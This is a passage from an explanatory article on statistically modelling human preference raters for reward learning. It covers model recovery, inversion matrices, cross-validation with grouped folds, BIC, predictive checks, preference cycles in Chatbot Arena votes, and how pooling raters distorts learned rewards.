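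Wilson and Collins tested their analysis on simulated data from five models of people choosing repeatedly between two slot machines. In the first model, people choose at random, perhaps with a preference for one machine. In the second, they repeat choices that paid off and switch after those that didn't. In the third, they gradually learn each machine's value, and in the fourth, they tend to repeat whatever they chose recently. The fifth combines learning with repetition. Wilson and Collins simulated each model 100 times and fit all five models to each dataset. The random model fit best on all of the datasets it had generated, but the combined model fit best on only 30% of its own.

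These percentages show how often each model wins when a known model produced the ratings. A developer with real ratings needs the reverse, because they know which model won and want to know which one produced the ratings. Wilson and Collins call the table of these reverse probabilities an inversion matrix. If the developer considers all the models equally likely beforehand, they can compute it by dividing each entry in the confusion matrix by the total of its column.

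The inversion matrix reverses the impression that the confusion matrix gives. When the random model won, it had generated the data only 54% of the time, because noisy data from the other models often look random. For the combined model, the figure was 97%. The combined model rarely won, even on its own data, because the score penalised its extra parameters, but it almost never won on data from other models. A win for a simple model may therefore mean only that people's choices were noisy. All the models became easier to identify when the simulated people chose less randomly.

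Suppose a developer compares the plain Bradley-Terry model with a version that has a position term, and simulates raters under both.

| Model that produced the answers | Plain model wins | Position model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 95% | 5% |
| Position | 60% | 40% |

If both models are equally likely beforehand, the plain model is correct in 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) = 61% of the cases where it wins, and the position model is correct in 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05) = 89% of the cases where it wins. So if the plain model wins, the developer has learned only a little about whether raters have a position habit.

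The assumption of equal starting odds matters. If the developer knows from earlier projects that 90% of rater groups have such a habit, a win for the plain model is right only 0.1 × 0.95 / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.60) = 15% of the time, so the raters probably have the habit even though the model without it won.

More ratings would improve these recovery rates. Rates like these could come from about 500 ratings and a habit that adds 0.17 to the log-odds of choosing the left-hand answer, so that raters choose it 54% of the time when two answers are equally good. With 2,000 ratings and the same 5% rate of false alarms, the position model would win on about 93% of the datasets simulated from it. If both models were equally likely at the start, the winning model would then be the correct one more than 90% of the time. Before recruiting anyone, a developer can run a few simulations like this to estimate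 how many ratings are needed.

The percentages in a confusion matrix also have margins of error. With 100 simulated datasets from a model, a recovery rate of 40% could be off by about 10 percentage points.

### A success and a failure

Zhou, Nagy and colleagues (2026), in *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning*, used model recovery to support a claim about memory. Ninety-six people learned melodies and played them back, and the researchers compared five models of how people compress a tune. The model that did best for 53 people assumes that learners store reusable patterns in two libraries, one for the current tune and one that carries over between tunes. A model with a single library did best for 21.

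They simulated raters using parameter values fitted to the participants, so the test covered the behaviour that people showed. The two-library model won on 98% of its own simulated datasets, the one-library model on 88%, and the other three on 68% to 73%. In the inversion matrix, the two-library model had generated the data in 76% of its wins, and the one-library model in 55%.

The analysis also recovered the parameters of the two-library model reasonably well. The rank correlations between true and recovered values (Kendall's τ) ranged from 0.56 to 0.73. Ignoring ties, this means the recovered values would put two randomly chosen simulated people in the right order 78% to 86% of the time. That is accurate enough to study broad differences between people, but not to treat any one person's estimate as exact.

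It is easy to read these tables the wrong way round, as the paper's main text does when it attributes the 55% to other models often fitting the one-library model's data best. The one-library model fitted best on 88% of the datasets it had produced. The 55% arises because it also fitted best on many datasets that simpler models had produced, as the supplement explains.

Garrido-Pérez, Lemoine and colleagues (2025) were less successful in *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task*. They studied how 23 people updated their beliefs about payoffs in a game where a first choice leads probabilistically to one of two further choices, which may pay money. They compared a full model containing several updating mechanisms with three simpler versions, each missing one mechanism, and with a separate reinforcement-learning model. They had hoped that adding response times, through a drift-diffusion model,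 would show which version was right.

The analysis always correctly identified data simulated from the outside rival, but it often attributed data simulated from the full model to one of the simpler versions. On the real data, two common scores that penalise extra parameters disagreed. The harsher score favoured two of the simpler versions, and the milder one favoured the full model.

The researchers chose the full model because the analysis often misclassified it as one of the two simpler versions. This seems too generous to the full model. The simulations show that a result favoring a simpler version is ambiguous, which is a reason to doubt that result but only a weak reason to believe the full model. The researchers also repeated their later analyses with the two simpler versions, which is a better response to the ambiguity.

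Their simulations also drew parameter values evenly from the whole range the fitting allowed, rather than from the values fitted to the participants, so recovery for people like the participants could be better or worse than in the simulations. With 23 simulated datasets per model, a recovery rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 20 points.

Yet adding response times greatly improved parameter recovery. Without them, the correlation between true and recovered values exceeded 0.6 for only one parameter of the full model; with them, it exceeded 0.84 for seven of eleven. So an analysis can estimate each model's parameters well and still fail to identify the right model. Each fit used 35 random starts, which makes a poor search a less likely cause. The more likely cause, as the researchers suggest, is that the full model contains the simpler ones. When one of its mechanisms has little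 effect, the full model and the version without that mechanism predict almost the same choices.

Rater models have the same structure, because the plain model is a position model with a habit of zero. Confusing the two matters to a developer only if the wrong model leads to worse behaviour, and it may not. In the invented example, where the true gap is 1 and the habit adds only 0.17, the plain model would return a gap of 0.99 if the orders were balanced, but 1.17 if A were always on the left.

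### Judging recovery by what the reward produces

To test recovery, Knox and colleagues generated 100 random versions of a delivery task in which a vehicle crosses a grid to a destination, with good and bad squares along the way. For each version, they simulated raters who compared clips of three random moves. Some raters judged by the rewards within the clip (partial return) and others by how far the moves fell short of the best available (regret). The researchers then learned a reward from each set of answers, using the model that matched how those raters judged. They worked out the best behaviour under the learned reward and scored it with the true reward.

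Scoring the behaviour ignores harmless differences between the learned reward and the true one. Random behaviour scores 0 on the researchers' scale, and the best possible behaviour scores 1. The table shows how many of the 100 tasks ended with a score above 0.9.

| Simulated comparisons | Raters judge by partial return | Raters judge by regret |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41 | 51 |
| 30 | 73 | 83 |
| 300 | 86 | 97 |
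| 3,000 | 91 | 96 |

The regret model did better at every dataset size, whether or not the simulated raters made mistakes. Each model learned only from raters simulated to judge as it assumes, so the result shows how useful ratings would be if people judged that way, but not whether they do. It also doesn't test model recovery, because neither model learned from the other's raters.

The tasks were also easy. Three comparisons were enough for a good result in about half of them, partly because each reward function had only a handful of numbers to learn, while a neural network that scores chatbot answers has far more. For regret, going from 300 comparisons to 3,000 made no difference, so the last few failures probably weren't caused by too few ratings. The fitting method may have caused them, since it only approximated regret.

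That approximation used a library of behaviours that were optimal for randomly chosen rewards. For their own delivery task, the researchers removed any behaviour that was also optimal for the true reward. Keeping those behaviours would have given the analysis part of the answer, which isn't available for real raters whose goals are unknown. The researchers also tuned the fitting settings on simulated preferences until each model learned the task perfectly from error-free answers. Tuning on simulations avoids choosing settings because they give the preferred result on the real data.

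Simulation also helped them fix their study of real people. With the first batch of human ratings, the reward learned under the partial return model led to worse behaviour than acting at random. After examining simulated preferences, the researchers suspected that the ratings lacked comparisons between clips that reached the end of the task and clips that didn't, and between clips that ended at different times. They collected more ratings of both kinds. With all the ratings combined, the partial return model also led to near-optimal behaviour. A developer who runs such simulations first could include these comparisons from the start.

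A developer can run the same test for a chatbot by treating an existing reward model as the true reward, simulating raters who choose according to it, and training a new reward model on their choices. The developer then trains the chatbot on the new reward model and scores its answers with the original.

### Raters who follow none of the models

Successful recovery shows that the analysis works if raters follow one of the candidate models. Wilson and Collins call this the best case and think it probably never holds, because the mind is more complicated than any model of it. A developer can also simulate raters who follow none of the candidates and see how the analysis behaves.

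Zhang and colleagues did something similar with their model of human choice, fitting it to choices made by three standard algorithms that work differently from the model. Some results made sense, such as the drop in estimated β when they made one algorithm explore at random more often. But the estimates also indicated a strong habit of repeating the last choice in all three algorithms, although none has such a habit built in. The algorithms repeat a choice because it still looks best, but someone who saw only the estimates could easily mistake this for a habit.

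For ratings, the most useful simulations are of failures that would do harm. In the earlier pair of summaries, one keeps an important caveat. Suppose that raters who notice the caveat prefer that summary by 3, while raters who miss it prefer the shorter one by 0.5. If half of them notice, 67% choose the summary with the caveat and the Bradley-Terry model returns a gap of 0.69, which has the right sign but is far too small. If only 10% notice, 44% choose it and the gap is −0.26, so the system would learn to drop the caveat.

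The sign changes when about 21% of raters notice the caveat. The simulation can't show how many real raters would notice, but the developer could test whether the share is higher than that by planting similar caveats in a few test pairs, as described earlier.

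## Comparing models on new choices and checking the winner

After fitting every candidate model to the real ratings, the developer has to decide which one to believe. Fit to those same ratings is a poor guide, because a model with more parameters almost always fits them better. Wilson and Collins describe an extreme case, a model with one parameter for every choice, set to whatever the person chose. This model fits perfectly but can't predict any other choice. The usual protection against this overfitting is to score models on held-out choices, which are not used in the fitting.

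Cross-validation uses every answer for both fitting and scoring, though never at the same time:

1. Divide the ratings into ten equal parts, called folds.
2. Fit each rater model to nine of the folds, estimating everything unknown, including the rewards.
3. Calculate each fitted model's log loss on the tenth fold.
4. Repeat until each fold has been left out once, then average the ten losses.

Every model should get the same folds. Any modelling decision that depends on the ratings, such as how to measure length, belongs in step 2. If a developer tries twenty measures of length on all the ratings and keeps the best, the held-out answers have already influenced the model and its score will look too good.

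The difference between two models' losses also needs a margin of error. Answers from one person tend to resemble each other, so 1,800 answers from 50 raters contain less information than 1,800 answers from 1,800 people. To allow for this, the developer can draw 50 raters at random with replacement, recalculate the average difference in loss, and repeat a thousand times. If one model leads in nearly all of these samples, its lead doesn't depend on a few unusual people.

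### What to hold out

A good score means different things depending on which answers the developer held out.

| Held out | What a good score supports |
|---|---|
| Single answers | Predicting more answers from the same raters about the same pairs |
| Whole comparisons | Predicting choices between new pairs of outputs for familiar prompts |
| Raters | Predicting people who gave no ratings |
| Prompts | Predicting choices about new requests |
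| Kinds of task | Predicting, for example, choices about computer code after fitting to choices about essays |

A learned reward has to score new answers to new prompts, so holding out single answers is rarely enough. For most chatbots, holding out whole prompts is the sensible minimum. A developer who will also use the reward on tasks the raters never saw should hold out whole kinds of task and expect a worse validation score.

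The same choice arises with benchmarks for reward models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) uses new prompts written by people, whereas most earlier benchmarks reused prompts from popular tests of the chatbots themselves. When prompts are reused, a reward model may seem to predict a chatbot's score on a test only because the test and the benchmark share prompts. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) re-tested ten reward models on prompts from an open pool, and their ranking differed substantially from the one on conventional benchmarks. The study selected the cases on which the models disagreed most, so ordinary new prompts might change the ranking less.

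### How information leaks between folds

Assigning individual judgments to folds at random usually puts the same prompts and raters in both the training and test data, so a model that has only memorised them can appear to have learned what people value. Suppose many raters judge each pair of responses and 80% of them prefer the same one, but no learnable rule predicts which one. A model that memorises each pair's percentage gets a log loss of 0.50 on held-out judgments of the same pairs. On new pairs it can do no better than a coin flip, which gets 0.69.

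Information can also leak through raters. Suppose all the answers are equally good, and half the raters choose the left-hand answer 73% of the time while the other half choose the right-hand one 73% of the time. A model with a position term for each rater gets a loss of 0.58 on further choices by those raters. It has no estimate of which side a new rater favors, so its loss goes back to 0.69. The lower figure is relevant if the developer only wants to correct these raters' choices for their habits, but it would be misleading as a forecast of how well the model predicts the public's choices.

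The remedy is to keep all answers that share a prompt, or all that share a rater, in the same fold. Repeated items, reworded versions and near-identical prompts should also stay together. So should the reversed copies that some developers add to their data, because a copy in the training folds reveals the held-out answer exactly.

Testing on new raters and new prompts at once requires leaving more data out of the fit. If the developer divides both into ten groups, each round tests the model on one group of raters answering one group of prompts, which is about 1% of the ratings. The developer fits the model to the 81% that involve neither group and leaves the other 18% unused. Covering the whole dataset takes a hundred rounds, which may be too much computation for a large neural network.

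### Charging for parameters with BIC

Cross-validation isn't always practical. There may be too few ratings to set some aside, or each answer may depend on the ones before it. Wilson and Collins describe an alternative, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which fits each model to all the data and then penalises it for every parameter:

BIC = (number of parameters) × ln(number of choices) − 2 × log-likelihood

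The log-likelihood is the sum of the log probabilities that the model gave to the observed choices, which equals the number of choices times the negative log loss. The model with the lowest BIC wins. BIC approximates the probability of the data under a model, averaged over the parameter values it allows. A flexible model could have produced many different datasets, so it gives less probability to any particular one.

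With 1,812 choices, the logarithm is 7.50, so BIC favors an extra parameter only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 3.75, which means lowering the average log loss by about 0.002. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), a common alternative, requires a gain of only 1. A position term that raised the log-likelihood by 2 would be kept under AIC and dropped under BIC, so the developer should choose the criterion beforehand, using simulated raters to see which one recovers the right model more often.

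BIC suits rater models with a handful of parameters. It is of little use for a neural reward model with billions of them, because the parameter count is a poor measure of how flexible such a network is in practice. BIC also treats the choices as independent once the model's parameters are fixed. If 1,812 answers come from 50 people, the right sample size for a parameter that describes how people differ may be nearer 50 than 1,812. BIC has no equivalent of holding out prompts or tasks, so a low BIC supports only claims about more data of the same kind.

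### A comparison on real raters

Knox and colleagues used cross-validation to compare two accounts of how people judge short clips of behaviour. In one, people judge by partial return, the sum of the rewards within the clip. In the other, they judge by regret, how far the clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. The researchers recruited 143 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them to drive a delivery van across a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick, while a coin added $1 and a roadblock subtracted $1. Because the instructions gave these amounts and made profit the goal, the researchers knew the reward function and could test the rater models separately from it.

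Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips, choosing "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell". The researchers dropped the "can't tell" answers and counted "same" as half a choice for each clip. They also removed 58 people who scored poorly on a quiz about the task, and another 35 who at least once preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. That left 50 raters and 1,812 preferences over 1,245 different pairs.

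For each model, they fitted a single number to nine folds, the scale of the rewards, which has the same effect as β. The tenth fold gave these results:

| Model | Log loss on held-out choices | Average probability per choice |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Three free weights | 0.548 | 58% |

The last column, e^(−loss), is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to people's actual choices. Regret leads partial return by only two percentage points, but over 1,812 choices that adds up to about 85 units of log-likelihood. Low probabilities are partly unavoidable here because each "same" answer has a loss of at least 0.69, even if the model predicts an even split. Nobody knows how predictable the other answers could have been.

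A simpler analysis that needed no choice formula supported the same conclusion. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more from start to end (rank correlations of at least 0.3). Partial return ignores those prospects, so no value of β could reproduce the pattern.

The fitting and test folds shared the same raters and some of the same pairs. With only one number to fit, this overlap can hardly have helped either model, but it means the losses only measure how well the models predict more answers from these 50 people about this one map. The researchers also chose many pairs on which the two models disagree. This makes the comparison efficient, but the gap between the models could well be smaller on randomly chosen clips.

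The filtering is a greater limitation. Only 35% of the recruits remained, and they were the ones who understood the task, as the regret model assumes raters do. The filter may also explain why adding a lapse rate for random guesses did not lower any model's loss, which surprised Knox and colleagues. Lapses show up mostly on easy questions, and the researchers had removed everyone who got the easiest one wrong, which was 35 of the 85 people who passed the quiz. A developer who plans to use everyone's ratings should compare the models on everyone's ratings too.

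The model in the table's last row fits better than regret, which had beaten only weak alternatives. It gives separate weights to the value of the clip's starting point, the rewards within the clip and the value of its end point. Regret fixes these weights at −1, 1 and 1, and partial return fixes them at 0, 1 and 0. The fitted weights, scaled so that the largest is 1, were −0.53, 1 and 0.94, so people gave the starting point about half the weight that regret assumes. The model improves on regret by about 45 units of log-likelihood, well above the 7.5 that BIC would require for two extra parameters.

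### From better predictions to better behaviour

Knox and colleagues also learned a reward from the human ratings under each model and scored the resulting behaviour as in their simulations, where random behaviour scores 0 and the best possible scores 1. With subsets of about 180 ratings or more, both models always led to scores above 0.9, and the regret model's were usually slightly higher. With subsets of 18 to 91 ratings, the regret model reached that level more often. They then tried the learned rewards on 100 other maps with the same true reward and found no statistically significant difference between the models at any dataset size.

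These results include the second round of ratings described earlier, which the researchers collected solely to help the partial return model. With only the 1,437 ratings from the first round, behaviour from the partial return model scored −12.7, while behaviour from the regret model scored 0.999. The partial return model did poorly because the first round lacked pairs in which the clips ended at different times.

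Cross-validation on the first round could not have exposed this problem. Two rewards that differ only by a constant per step can have exactly the same held-out loss, even if one sends the van to its destination and the other keeps it driving forever. Collecting extra data to help the weaker model was fair, and it was more informative than just reporting a large defeat because it showed that much of the difference in behaviour came from which clips people compared.

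The winning model can also be the riskier choice if it is wrong. When the researchers fitted each model to simulated raters who followed the other, the rewards learned with the partial return model led to better behaviour than those learned with the regret model. They don't find this worrying, since real people did not seem to judge by partial return. A developer with a different task and a small winning margin has more reason to worry, and could try the rewards learned with both models to see whether they lead to different behaviour.

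### When the best-scoring model can't produce the behaviour

A model can come out best in a comparison and still fail to reproduce the main pattern in people's behavior. Wilson and Collins recount an example from Palminteri and colleagues (2017) in which a simulated learner chooses repeatedly between two options. One option gives larger rewards at first, and then the rewards reverse. The learner gradually switches to the other option.

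Two models could explain the learner's choices. In the first, people tend to repeat their recent choices regardless of reward, while in the second, they repeat a choice that was just rewarded and switch after one that wasn't. The repetition model predicts better on every quantitative measure because the learner changes its choices slowly and so usually repeats them. But when the analyst simulates the repetition model from scratch, it doesn't switch after the reversal, because its choices don't depend on rewards.

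The two tests give the model different histories. In the scoring, it predicts each choice from the learner's real earlier choices, so its predictions switch one choice after the learner does. In the simulation, it has only its own earlier choices, which the reversal does not affect. Wilson and Collins conclude that the analyst should discard the repetition model despite its better score. They also treat the other model's worse score as a warning that it lacks something important, perhaps a tendency to repeat.

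A model that uses a rater's earlier answers, for instance to describe drift during a session, can predict later answers well without explaining how the rater chooses. For example, a rule that predicts each answer to a repeated item by copying the first answer would do well with raters who answer consistently, but it wouldn't explain how they arrived at the first answer. Most rater models avoid this problem because they treat each comparison separately.

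The average probability per choice is also a poor measure of whether a model is right, because it depends on how noisy the people are. In another example from Wilson and Collins, one simulated learner sees a picture on each trial and learns which of three buttons is rewarded for that picture. A second learner can't see the pictures and learns only which button is rewarded most often. The first learner makes many random errors and the second makes few, so both are right about two-thirds of the time. A model that assumes the learner sees the pictures gives higher probabilities to the choices of the learner who can't see them than to those of the learner who can. Simulating the model with the parameters fitted to the learner who can't see the pictures exposes the mistake, because the model gets more answers right than that learner did.

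The same test is useful for ratings that include planted errors. If raters simulated from the fitted model catch 90% of the errors and real raters catch 60%, the model is wrong about what raters notice, even if its average loss is low.

### Running a predictive check

A predictive check makes this kind of simulation routine. The steps are:

1. Before fitting, list the patterns that matter and write down how to measure each one.
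2. Measure them in the real ratings.
3. Fit the winning model and simulate a complete set of answers from it, with the same raters, pairs, orders and repeats as in the real study.
4. Measure the same patterns in the simulated answers.
5. Repeat the simulation about a thousand times, and see where the real value falls in the range of simulated ones.

Unlike parameter recovery, this compares the simulated answers with those of real people. For ratings, at least four patterns are worth checking.

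| Pattern | Prediction of a Bradley-Terry model with one reward | Likely cause of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Share choosing the left-hand answer | 50%, if each pair appears equally often in both orders | Position habit |
| Share choosing the longer answer, at each difference in length | Depends on the fitted rewards | Length habit, or a reward model that handles length badly |
| Log-odds added up around a loop of outputs | Zero, apart from sampling noise | Attention that varies between pairs, or a mixture of different raters |
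| Agreement when a rater repeats an item | The same as agreement between two raters | Lasting differences between raters |

The effect of presentation order is the easiest to check. With 1,000 comparisons in balanced orders, the left option will be chosen in 47% to 53% of comparisons in nearly all datasets simulated from a model without a position term. If the real raters chose it 56% of the time, the model needs a position term.

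Suppose 70% of raters choose A on an item, and some raters judge it twice. A model with one shared reward predicts that these raters will give the same answer both times in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases. With 500 repeats, the simulated rates would mostly lie between 54% and 62%. If real raters give the same answer twice 70% of the time, the model is missing lasting differences between people. Its log loss might not reveal this, because without information about individual raters, 70% is the best possible prediction for every answer to that item.

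The length check is less conclusive. A model that gives each output its own reward can pass the check even if those rewards include the raters' bias about length, so the developer still needs the padded answers described earlier.

With enough ratings, every model will fail some check, because no formula matches people exactly. The size of the mismatch matters more than its statistical significance. If raters really choose the left-hand option 50.8% of the time, that bias could be significant in a very large dataset and make no practical difference to the rewards. Some failures will also be false alarms, and someone who checks twenty patterns at the usual 5% level should expect about one. A failed check shows where to improve the model, and the improved version then has to go through the comparison and the checks again.

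### Checking for cycles

Cycles of comparisons test the assumption that a single reward per output can explain the choices. Xing proves that it can do so perfectly if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle. If each log-odds is a difference between two rewards, then going from A to B to C and back gives (A − B) + (B − C) + (C − A), which equals zero. Conversely, if every cycle adds up to zero, all paths between two outputs give the same total, so the analyst can set one output's reward to zero and find any other by adding log-odds along a path to it.

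Xing's earlier example, with log-odds of 0.4 for A over B, 2.0 for B over C and 0.4 for A over C, fails this test, because the loop adds up to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0. The Bradley-Terry fit puts B first there because, when the three pairs are equally common, it ranks the outputs by their total share of wins:

- A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, for a total of 1.20.
- B wins 40% against A and 88% against C, for a total of 1.28.
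- C wins 40% against A and 12% against B, for a total of 0.52.

The fitted rewards imply choices that differ widely from the real ones:

| Comparison | Raters | Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 88% | 75% |

The Bradley-Terry model's log loss is 0.61, well below the 0.69 of a random responder. If these were the only two models compared, the Bradley-Terry model would be selected even though it ranks the best output second. A model that gives each pair its own log-odds could reach 0.57, the lowest possible loss for these choices. Including it in the comparison would reveal that the Bradley-Terry model is missing something, but would not identify what.

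Sampling noise also makes loops fail to add up, so the check needs enough ratings of each pair. With 100 ratings per pair, noise alone would typically move the sum around this loop by about 0.4, so a sum of 2.0 would be strong evidence of a cycle. That sum would be weak evidence with only 10 ratings per pair, because noise would typically move it by about 1.2. A typical preference dataset has one rating per pair of answers, which is too few for this check. The developer can make the check possible by collecting many ratings of every pair within a few sets of three or more answers.

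### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

The analysis of Chatbot Arena votes mentioned earlier applies the same test to whole chatbots instead of single answers. Xing started with 57,477 votes on 64 chatbots, removed the 31% that were ties, and kept only pairs of chatbots with at least 100 remaining votes. The largest group connected by these pairs had 32 chatbots, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. It contained 43 independent loops, one for each pair beyond the 31 needed to connect all the chatbots.

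Xing then split the log-odds into a part that a single score per chatbot can explain and a cyclic part that it can't. The cyclic part accounted for 4.2% of the variation. To find out how much of that could be noise, Xing ran a predictive check, fitting a Bradley-Terry model, simulating votes from it 2,000 times with the real number of votes for each pair, and measuring the cyclic share each time. The simulated share averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% in 5% of the simulations. The probability of a simulated share at least as large as the real one was 0.008.

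The best single scores fit 0.0034 bits per vote worse than a model with a separate percentage for each pair. Some of that gap arises because the separate percentages also fit noise. Correcting for this leaves the 0.0013 bits given earlier, or 0.0009 on the log-loss scale. Regret's lead over partial return in the delivery task was about fifty times as large.

A misfit this small would not change which model BIC selects. Giving every pair its own log-odds adds 43 parameters and raises the log-likelihood by about 35, but the gain would have to be more than 200 for BIC to favor the larger model. The Bradley-Terry model therefore wins the comparison but fails the predictive check on the same votes. Its single score is the better tool for predicting the next vote, even though it doesn't correctly describe how the votes arise.

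The evidence for cycles depends somewhat on how ties are counted and which pairs are included. It held up when Xing required at least 50 votes per pair (p = 0.046) or at least 200 (p = 0.008). It weakened to p = 0.06 when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, and disappeared when Xing also included pairs with few votes. Xing suspects that the ties dilute the signal. The excess of cycles was largest for coding prompts (8.1% observed, 4.5% expected) and absent for mathematics. This is weak evidence that answers that are harder to check produce more cycles, because the coding result could be chance (p = 0.088) and mathematics isn't obviously easy to check.

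Xing cautions that the site chose which chatbots to pair and that pooling voters could explain the cycles without inattention. This can happen even if each voter follows the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. Suppose half the voters see a score gap of 3 between A and B and the same gap between B and C, while the other half see no differences. Overall, 73% prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C. A single set of scores that fits both results would predict that 88% prefer A to C, but only 75% do.

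*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) also tests the one-score assumption on Arena votes and has the same difficulty. The effect it reports could come from differences in voters' tastes for features that related chatbots share, or from the similarity of the chatbots within a single vote, and the Arena data can't separate these two explanations.

If the developer only needs the best option, cycles further down the list are harmless. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examined a selection of chatbots in an Arena dataset and found that GPT-4 beat each of the others head to head, even though the votes did not fit a consistent ordering of them all. It is worth checking directly whether one output beats all the others and whether the fitted rewards rank it first. In Xing's three-output example, A beats both other outputs, but the Bradley-Terry fit does not rank it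 first.

### Better predictions from the wrong mechanism

A model may predict new choices well and pass every check on the list and still be wrong about why people chose as they did. This matters for ratings because the rater model is meant to separate what people value from everything else that affects their answers.

Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, tested how far a model that predicts choices well can still be wrong about the mechanism behind them, using simulated people whose rules were known. In one task, each person chose 200 times among four options with drifting payoffs. Xie varied how much they relied on what they had learned about payoffs and how much on a habit of repeating, or avoiding, their last choice. Xie trained three kinds of neural network to predict the choices, including a fine-tuned version of the language model Llama 3.1,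 along with a simple learning model that had one learning rate and one β for everybody. Xie then tested the models on simulated people whose choices were not in the training data.

Xie then replaced each person's record of past payoffs with somebody else's, left the choices as they were, and looked at how the predictions changed. The rule that had generated the choices provided the correct response to this swap. These are the results for people who relied entirely on payoffs:

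| Predictor | Log loss | Rise in loss after the swap | Error in response to the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rule | 0.36 | 2.07 | 0 |
| Llama | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| GRU (a small recurrent network) | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Transformer | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| Simple learning model | 0.56 | not given | 0.41 |

The last column shows how far the changes in the predicted probabilities were from the correct changes. Llama's loss was close to the best possible, yet its predictions barely changed when the payoffs did. Someone who looked only at Llama would conclude that these people cared little about payoffs, when payoffs were all they cared about. The simple model had the worst loss, but the changes in its predictions were the closest to correct.

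Llama could do this because past choices partly reveal past payoffs. Someone who keeps choosing the same option has probably been doing well with it. Even a version of Llama given no payoff data reached a loss of 0.48, far below the 1.39 of random guessing among four options.

Simple models are not always more faithful, though. In a second task, people searched a grid on which neighbouring squares had similar payoffs. Llama predicted their choices better than the simple model did (1.95 against 2.18) and responded more accurately to the swap (an error of 0.37 against 0.49). These people generalised from one square to its neighbours, which the simple model could not do. Xie fine-tuned Llama only once for each condition, so its exact position in either ranking is uncertain. The first task is still enough to show that a model can predict well without having the right mechanism.

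Ratings allow the same kind of shortcut. If better answers in the data also tend to be longer, a reward model can predict held-out choices well from length alone. Holding out prompts or raters won't expose this as long as length and quality are also correlated in the test folds.

Xie's swap suggests a more direct test, in which real raters show how the model's predictions should change. The developer takes a sample of answers, inserts a factual error into each without changing its length or style, and has new raters compare the altered answers with the same alternatives as before. Suppose the share of raters preferring these answers falls from 70% to 30%, but the fitted model's prediction falls only from 70% to 65%. In that case, the model has been predicting choices mostly from something other than accuracy, and training a system on its rewards would do little to discourage such errors.

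## Allowing for differences between raters

If raters agree with themselves more often than with each other, one set of parameters can't describe them all. A developer can still use complete pooling, which fits one reward function and one β to everybody's answers, as standard RLHF does, or can fit each rater separately, using only that person's answers. A hierarchical model lies between these two. It gives each rater separate parameters but assumes that those parameters come from a common distribution, so everyone's answers help make each person's estimates less noisy.

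### What pooling recovers

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This helps most users slightly but greatly harms students who need the grant.

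Suppose the reward gap between an answer that mentions the grant and one that doesn't is −1 for 70% of raters and +5 for the other 30%. The average gap is 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 5 = +0.8, in favour of mentioning it. With β = 1, the larger group chooses the grant answer 26.9% of the time and the smaller group 99.3% of the time, so it wins 0.7 × 26.9% + 0.3 × 99.3% = 48.6% of comparisons. A pooled Bradley-Terry fit therefore returns a gap of about −0.06, and the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

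The pooled gap has the wrong sign because once a rater is almost certain to choose an answer, a larger gap barely raises the probability of that choice. If the smaller group's gap were 50 instead of 5, the average gap would rise to 14.3, but the grant answer's share would rise only to 48.8%.

With more than two outputs, the result also depends on which other outputs the developer included, because a fit to equally common pairs ranks outputs by their share of wins, as in Xing's three-output example. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooling therefore amounts to a voting rule called Borda count. Consider three outputs and raters who never make mistakes:

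| Raters | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 45% | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 5.5 | 1.45 | 0.45 |

A has the highest average reward, and 55% of raters prefer it to each of the others. But 45% of raters prefer B to A, and all prefer B to C, so B's Borda count is 72.5%, against 55% for A, and the fit ranks B first. Without C, the fit would rank A first.

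Raters who understood this could exploit it. If the larger group falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 45% and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters with differing preferences can have an incentive to misreport them.

Pooling still ranks outputs by their average reward if raters' departures from the average are independent across outputs and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each. Small random differences in taste might roughly meet these conditions, but a minority with a strong interest in one output violates them. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average reward from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data.

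### Averages that describe nobody

Psychologists faced a similar problem decades before RLHF. *Combining Information from Multiple Participants*, a textbook chapter, simulates 100 learners who guess until a moment of insight, which comes early for some and late for others, and then improve at a nearly constant rate. The average curve rises smoothly from the first trial, although no learner improves that way. The simulation imitates the rats in a 1953 learning experiment, whose average curve was misleading for the same reason.

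The chapter also describes William Estes's 1956 rule for when averaging is safe. An average curve keeps the shape of the individual curves if each parameter either stands alone or multiplies a function of the horizontal-axis variable alone. In a Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds meet this condition because β multiplies the reward gap. But pooling averages the choice probabilities, which don't meet it because β is inside an exponential.

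Suppose that all raters share the same rewards, but half have a β of 0.5 and half a β of 5. At a reward gap of 1, they choose the better output 62% and 99% of the time, which averages to 81% and implies a β of 1.4. At a gap of 4, they do so 88% and nearly 100% of the time, which averages to 94% and implies a β of 0.7. None of these raters lapses, but an analyst who saw only the pooled choices might add a lapse rate to explain the surprising number of mistakes on easy pairs.

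### Whose preferences the reward should represent

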